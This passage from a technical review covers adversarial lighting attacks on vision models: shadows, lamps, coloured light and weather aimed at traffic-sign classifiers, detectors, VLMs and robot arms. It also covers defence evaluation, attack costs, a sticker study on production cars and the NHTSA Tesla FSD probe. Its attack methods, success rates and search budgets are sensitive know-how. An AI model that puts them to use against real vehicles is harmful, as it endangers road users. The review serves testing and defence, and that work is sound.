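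Because the images were reused, the results also don't show whether LAMDA helps a classifier read shaded signs in general or only moves the harmful shadow positions away from those that fooled the fixed classifier. To find out, a tester would have to search for new shadows against each LAMDA model and each undefended one, with the same number of queries. If LAMDA no longer does better, it protects only against attackers who cannot query the model. That protection would still be useful, because an attacker may have no access to the classifier in a particular car.

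This test would take little compute, because a LAMDA classifier has no extra parts at run time and the shadow search needs only the classifier's output. Testing 1,000 signs with 500 queries each would take 500,000 classifications, or about eight minutes at 1,000 per second. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

The physical test used stickers, rather than light, on a speed limit 35 sign. Correct readings rose from 6 to 12 out of 16, but all 16 readings came from four photographs of one sign, each read by four models.

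### Why varying the brightness in training may not help

Many teams vary the brightness and contrast of their training images. Suppose a model learns to handle this by dividing every pixel by the image's average brightness. Halving or doubling all the light then has no effect, and the model passes any exposure test. But if a card blocks 80% of the light on the left half of a white sign, the right half is still five times as bright as the left after the division. A blue lamp aimed at one corner creates the same kind of difference in a single colour channel.

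The nearest published evidence is indirect. One of the nine defences compared with LAMDA was histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values before classification. Shadows lowered the undefended models' accuracy by 28 to 40 points, and equalisation recovered at most 4.5 of them. Several of its results on GTSRB differ from the undefended model's by 0.001 points, which is less than the effect of a single test image, so they are best read as no change. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe the method as a simple contrast adjustment but cite a version that adjusts small areas separately and should handle uneven light better.

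Training with changes to the whole image can sometimes protect a model against a shaped light. In simulation, random colour changes made a robot arm almost immune to a coloured spotlight, but apparently by teaching it to ignore colour. ChromaGuard was designed to avoid this loss of colour information. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve training one model with brightness changes and another without, then attacking both with shadows and coloured patches.

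### Checks by time, maps and other sensors

A system can also compare the model's answer with other information before acting on it. The simplest check is a vote over several frames. If a model misreads 30% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 frames will be wrong about 8% of the time. Collecting 11 frames takes 0.37 seconds at 30 frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 m in that time. Voting doesn't help when the errors persist from frame to frame, as they did in the outdoor shadow test.

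A map can reveal a missing stop sign or an implausible speed limit. The *Time Traveling* study, mentioned earlier for its shadow tests, uses older Street View photographs of the same sign in a similar way. But a real change, such as a temporary limit at roadworks, also conflicts with the map. The system therefore needs a rule for such conflicts, and slowing down is usually safer than trusting either source.

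Lidar emits its own light, so a shadow or a coloured lamp barely affects it. It could confirm that furniture is still there after a projector has erased it from a camera's depth map. But mirror sheets on the ground made lidar detectors report cars that did not exist, and lidar can't distinguish a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80 sign of the same shape. Cao and colleagues mention a proposal for signs that transmit their meaning by radio, which would need new roadside equipment.

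A sensor in a robot arm's gripper could detect the most common failure in the block-stacking test, where the arm continued without the cube. No published lighting test appears to have measured how many errors a map or a second sensor would prevent.

### Attacking the whole defended system

An adaptive attack must include every step of the finished system. If the system repairs images, the search must score each light after the repair. If it votes across frames, the score must cover the whole sequence. Defences that use random noise must be tested several times with each light, because a single run may succeed or fail by luck.

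A weaker test can overstate how well a defence works, as happened with diffusion purifiers. DiffPure, an early purifier, initially scored 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a later evaluation found such gains had been overestimated.

One common shortcut, called BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows why this works well against JPEG compression and simple blurring, which barely change a clean image, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. BPDA's failure against a purifier is therefore weak evidence that the purifier is secure.

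A stronger attack takes far more computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that averages over the purifier's randomness started from 64 images and ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors, about 1.5 processor-hours per image. Another attempt, which trained a network to imitate the purifier, took about 2,000 hours. A light search avoids the gradient problem because it needs only outputs, but it must run the purifier for every query. If purifying an image takes one second, a search with 500 queries takes more than eight minutes per image.

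### The order of checks on a limited budget

A team with limited time should begin with the tests that can reject a defence cheaply:

1. Measure the undefended model in ordinary light and under a few hundred random lights of each kind expected at the site. If only one kind causes errors, look for a defence against that kind.
2. Check the camera. Find out whether it has an infrared filter, and record what automatic exposure and white balance do under the added light.
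3. Run the defence on clean images, including colours and signs that are rare in the training data. Reject it if it costs more accuracy than the application can spare.
4. Test it on stored attack images made for the undefended model. A poor result is enough to reject the defence, but a good one proves little.
5. Repeat the random lights from the first step on the defended model, including kinds of light that the defence was not designed for.
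6. Run a new search against the complete defended system, with at least as many queries as against the undefended one. Two hundred images are enough for a margin of about seven points. If the purifier or simulator is slow, use fewer images rather than a weaker search.
7. Set up the most harmful lights in front of the real camera, with voting and any other checks switched on. For rain, Zhai and colleagues used a watering can and an electric fan.

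## What has not been tested, why, and what follows for systems in use

Testers can start from many published attacks on traffic signs, but there may be none for several other combinations of light and task.

### What published attacks cover

The table sorts attacks by the kind of light and the type of model. D stands for a digital test and P for a physical one. The entries come from the earlier sections and from the light-based examples in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on the vision systems of self-driving cars. "None" means neither source includes such an attack, so a wider search might still find one.

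| Light | Traffic signs | Detection of objects and lanes | Depth | VLMs | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One white or infrared light | D, P | P, pulsed lamp | D, P | D | D |
| Shadow | D, P | D, P, lanes only | None | D | D, no search |
| Coloured light | P | P, stop signs only | P, miniature room | D, P | D, P |
| Several light sources | None | None | None | D | P, no search |
| Weather | D | D | None | D | D, steering only |

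How thoroughly adversarial lighting has been explored depends on the type of attack and its target. At least eight studies direct some form of light at a sign, and four more darken one with real or simulated shadows. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) surveys optical attacks. A new paper on a single beam or shadow on a stop sign therefore adds to a well-studied area.

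The description fits the lower rows much better. In the "several light sources" row, only the digital attacks on vision-language models involve a search. The robot entry, the block-stacking test under eight lamps, used a few fixed settings. Only Hu and colleagues' rain attack combines weather with added light. There are almost no physical weather tests, and the closest is the rain that Zhai and colleagues made with a watering can and a fan.

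Some filled cells also rest on little evidence. The physical result for coloured light and depth estimation comes from tests on a few pieces of one-twelfth-scale furniture, and the result for shadows and lane detection comes from a single full-size test on a very narrow lane.

### Why signs and older models dominate

Gupta and Passerone describe four attacks with light or shadow in detail, and all four target traffic signs. Two are the shadow and mirror attacks covered earlier. The third uses flickering LEDs to put rolling-shutter stripes on a sign. The fourth uses reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and light up at night in the car's headlights. The examples they give of attacks on pedestrian, vehicle and lane detectors mostly use printed patterns, painted roads and solid objects.

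Traffic signs are convenient to attack because they are flat, so a program can draw a shadow on them without a 3D model, and because they come in a few dozen classes with one correct label each. To test depth estimation or a robot arm, the tester needs to know the shape of the scene and must decide how large an error counts as a failure. Research on printed attacks also favours convenient targets. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies of printed attacks on sign recognition, five of which used only stop signs in their physical tests.

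The models also tend to be old. Gupta and Passerone edited one picture of a car to simulate different weather and lighting, and gave each version to Inception-V3, a classifier from 2015. It labelled the car a "planetarium" under a sun flare, a "geyser" in snow and a "warplane" under random shadows. But it had labelled the original picture "racer" with only 12% confidence, so a small edit could easily have changed the label. Darkening the picture raised its confidence in "racer" to 73%. Gupta and Passerone say the example is only an illustration.

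Work on vision-language models has the same problem. The coloured-triangle, relighting and rain attacks, published in 2025 and 2026, were all tested on the same six larger models, which date from 2023 or early 2024. All three teams used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to grade the answers, but none reported attacking the grader. Reusing old models makes the results easier to compare, and these three papers, each with 300 COCO photographs, are the closest the field has to a shared benchmark. But they don't show how a current model would respond to the same attacks.

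### Preset lighting, missing gradients and no common test

Most driving simulators let the user change the lighting, so a search could in principle run on them. According to Phute and colleagues, however, existing datasets and test pipelines often offer lighting and weather only as presets. With these presets, a tester can run a model at noon, at sunset and in rain and report the worst result, but cannot move the sun by two degrees to see whether a shadow crosses a pedestrian.

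The lack of gradients in simulators is a weaker explanation. Phute and colleagues compared eight simulation tools, and only their own, UNDREAM, provided gradients. Other differentiable renderers lack complex weather and moving scenes. But a search over a few lamps doesn't need gradients. The spotlight attack on robot arms worked without them, using six parameters. Gradients matter more for effects like snowfall, where the search has to adjust the positions of thousands of flakes.

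Attack software also uses limits that don't suit lighting. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists 50 well-known attack methods and describes nearly all of them by a limit on how far the altered pixels may differ from the originals. Changes in lighting easily exceed such limits. For example, doubling the light on a grey surface raises its pixel value from 100 to about 137, more than four times the change of 8 levels that pixel attacks often allow. Testers therefore have to set a new limit, such as a maximum lux or number of lamps, and each team chooses its own.

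Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, reviewed 94 physical attacks and called for standard benchmarks and criteria. Three years later, Gupta and Passerone found that studies still used different datasets, models, metrics and assumptions about the attacker. They propose reporting how performance declines as the lighting or weather gets more severe, instead of a single success rate, and recording the random seeds and number of trials. For driving, they would add the collision rate and how often a human has to take over. A standard benchmark would make results comparable, but one with only fixed images would have the same weakness as the stored attack images used to test LAMDA.

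### Daylight and weather

Wang and colleagues tested cars on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, but 18,000 lux was already too bright for SLAP's projector. Researchers therefore test lamps indoors or at dusk, where fewer have access to a car and a safe road.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the shadow attack on the sign recognition of a production car. Strong daylight cannot explain this, because sunlight does not hinder attacks that use shadows or mirrors. Nor can the cost of materials, because a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow costs no more than a printed sticker.

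Outdoor tests are hard to repeat under the same conditions because sunlight changes. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, because someone had to change the sign and bring the car back to the start. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and the light would change completely in that time. They suggest an indoor test site with controlled lighting, but they know of no study of attacks on automated driving that has used one, and they doubt whether it would reproduce outdoor conditions accurately.

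Weather is even harder to test. A team can wait for fog, but it may thin between the run with an attack and the run without it, so the difference between the runs would include the change in weather. Recording both conditions at the same time with two cameras avoids this problem, as in the lens-scratch experiment, where one camera had a clean cover. That works for drops on the lens but not for fog or snow in the air, which affect both cameras.

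### What a search costs

ITA's relighting search needs up to 4,000 images per photograph (20 lights in each of 200 rounds), or 1.2 million for 300 photographs. MSLA, the coloured-triangle attack, makes up to 10,000 overlays per photograph, but drawing a triangle takes almost no time. The table uses ITA's reported 40 minutes per photograph and assumes MSLA can draw and classify 1,000 overlays per second.

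| Search | Images | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| ITA, one photograph | 4,000 | 40 minutes |
| ITA, 300 photographs | 1.2 million | 200 hours |
| ITA, 30 frames of one approach to a sign | 120,000 | 20 hours |
| MSLA, one photograph | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| MSLA, 300 photographs | 3 million | 50 minutes |

The controls recommended earlier add to this time. It would take another 200 hours to give random lights as many attempts as the search, and 200 more to search for harmful redrawings under neutral light. The total would be 600 hours for one target model, or 2,400 for the four versions of CLIP, which may be one reason teams leave these controls out.

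At $2 an hour for a graphics processor, 600 hours would cost $1,200, which is still modest. Computing cost therefore does little to justify leaving out controls in tests on still photographs. It is a better reason for leaving them out in tests on video, where relighting 100 approaches to a sign would take 2,000 hours before any controls were added.

Searching with real lamps is much slower than simulation if someone has to move them by hand. If it takes a minute to move the lamps and take a picture, 4,000 arrangements take 67 hours for one object. A box of programmable lamps like the one Jin and colleagues built for their robot arm could test the same number in 67 minutes at one second per setting, not much longer than ITA needs to simulate them. The lamps would have fixed positions, but the pictures would show real light, without the distortions a relighting program can introduce. Nobody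 appears to have run such a search with several lamps.

### Stickers on production cars

A high success rate against a research model may not predict success against a product, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested printed attacks on four production cars. Their study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, did not include attacks with light, but it is the best available check on how well laboratory results apply to products.

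The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from four of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The team reproduced three published attacks, called RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to stop a detector from noticing a sign. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the attacks against two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. With three attacks and two public detectors, this gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

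In 28 of the 30 combinations, every run failed. The other two, both on stop signs with the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Laboratory results did not predict which attack would work: FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

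Three runs per combination are too few to rule out occasional success. By the Wilson method, no successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger, because all 84 runs across the 28 combinations failed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of US sign-recognition systems. That figure includes all sales of five brands, one of which they did not test but listed to keep the others anonymous. Without the untested brand, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand that is. Even this range assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system.

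### How a car's memory changes the result

Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes it detect a false one has to work only once.

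Suppose a car has m separate chances to register the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f₁, f₂ and so on. If the chances are independent:

hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has five chances and a 50% probability of working at each, it succeeds on 3% of approaches if it must work every time and on 97% if it must work only once. The table shows the results of the hiding formula for the three sticker attacks when the attacker has full access to the model. The results are averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times of up to one second.

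| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimates are probably too low because the multiplication assumes that results at different distances are independent. A sticker that succeeds or fails on a sign at one distance will tend to do the same at neighbouring distances.

Long-lasting memory also doesn't explain the pattern among the four cars. One of them no longer reacted to a sign that had been hidden for 20 seconds, the shortest time tested, yet all six attacks on it failed. The only car that any attack fooled did have a long memory. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones are at least as plausible a cause. The low speed also helped the cars by giving them far more chances to recognise the sign despite the sticker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover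 the 50 m before the sign at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

False signs seem to be the greater threat to products, as the formula predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports 97% success with printed patterns that two commercial systems mistook for signs. The closest equivalent with light is phantom spoofing, Gupta and Passerone's term for showing a picture of a pedestrian or a speed limit on an electronic display. A person would also see the picture, so this problem differs from that of a light that only a model misreads.

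Most lighting attacks on signs change a sign's label rather than hide a sign or invent one. Wang and colleagues didn't test label changes, but they point out that the result would depend on which reading the car keeps. The spinning infrared disc fooled most models from 15 or 20 m away, but few from 5 m. A car that kept its first reading of such a sign would be wrong, while one that replaced it with a later reading would probably correct itself in time to display the right limit, although it might already have reacted to the wrong one.

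A tester should therefore ask the manufacturer how long the system remembers a sign and whether it can revise a reading, then score the system over the vehicle's whole approach to a sign at realistic speeds. Sensors also differ between products. According to Gupta and Passerone, recent Teslas have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. A lamp that blinds one camera could affect the two very differently.

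### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Products already fail in difficult light without an attacker. After a Model S hit a white trailer in an early fatal crash, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Fang and colleagues cite the crash to show how much optics can affect a vision system. But the crash does not meet their own definition of an adversarial example, which a person must still be able to read correctly, because the driver missed the trailer too.

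The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a larger set of such failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024, after a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, as CarComplaints.com reported in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The original case also included three other crashes.

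About a year and a half later, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the regulator has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. NHTSA has not yet found the system defective.

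The central question is whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras. Part of the software is supposed to do this and alert the driver. In the crashes reviewed, NHTSA found that it did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each case, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software, but Jalopnik reports that the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

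The investigation was still open in July 2026. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing Electrek. One request concerns an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us". NHTSA believes it may show what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

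Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Outsiders can't reconstruct the conditions either, because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line.

The case points to a measurement that attack studies almost always leave out. They record whether a model gave the wrong answer, but not whether the system detected that its view had deteriorated. The case is not evidence that anyone could cause such a crash deliberately, nor do the attack studies provide evidence about FSD. Timing matters as much as detection, because in the "light" fog described earlier, with a visibility of about 100 m, a car at 100 km/h reaches an object 3.6 seconds after it comes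 into view. A tester should note when the system first warns the driver and how many seconds remain before the car reaches the object.

Radar would help in some of these conditions. Gupta and Passerone describe it as effective in all weather and any light, though it captures less detail than a camera. Jalopnik makes a similar claim for lidar, but Gupta and Passerone note that heavy rain, fog and snow can impair it.

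### What safety standards ask about light and weather

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, sets no lighting or weather test. In Gupta and Passerone's summary, even a fully autonomous system at Level 5 has to drive in all the conditions "for which the system is designed". A buyer can't tell from the level alone whether those conditions include low sun or dense fog, and so needs to know which conditions the manufacturer had in mind.

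The standard ISO 21448 is more relevant. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a working camera faces the sun. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets out a process rather than a fixed test with a list of lights and a pass mark, so two manufacturers can follow it and test very different lighting.

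Yan and Yin connect adversarial examples with SOTIF (ISO 21448), and a search for harmful light could help find triggering conditions. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The same bright patch on a sign could fall under ISO 21448 if a window reflected it there and under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone aimed a mirror. A manufacturer that assigns the two standards to different teams should make sure that one of the teams tests the patch.
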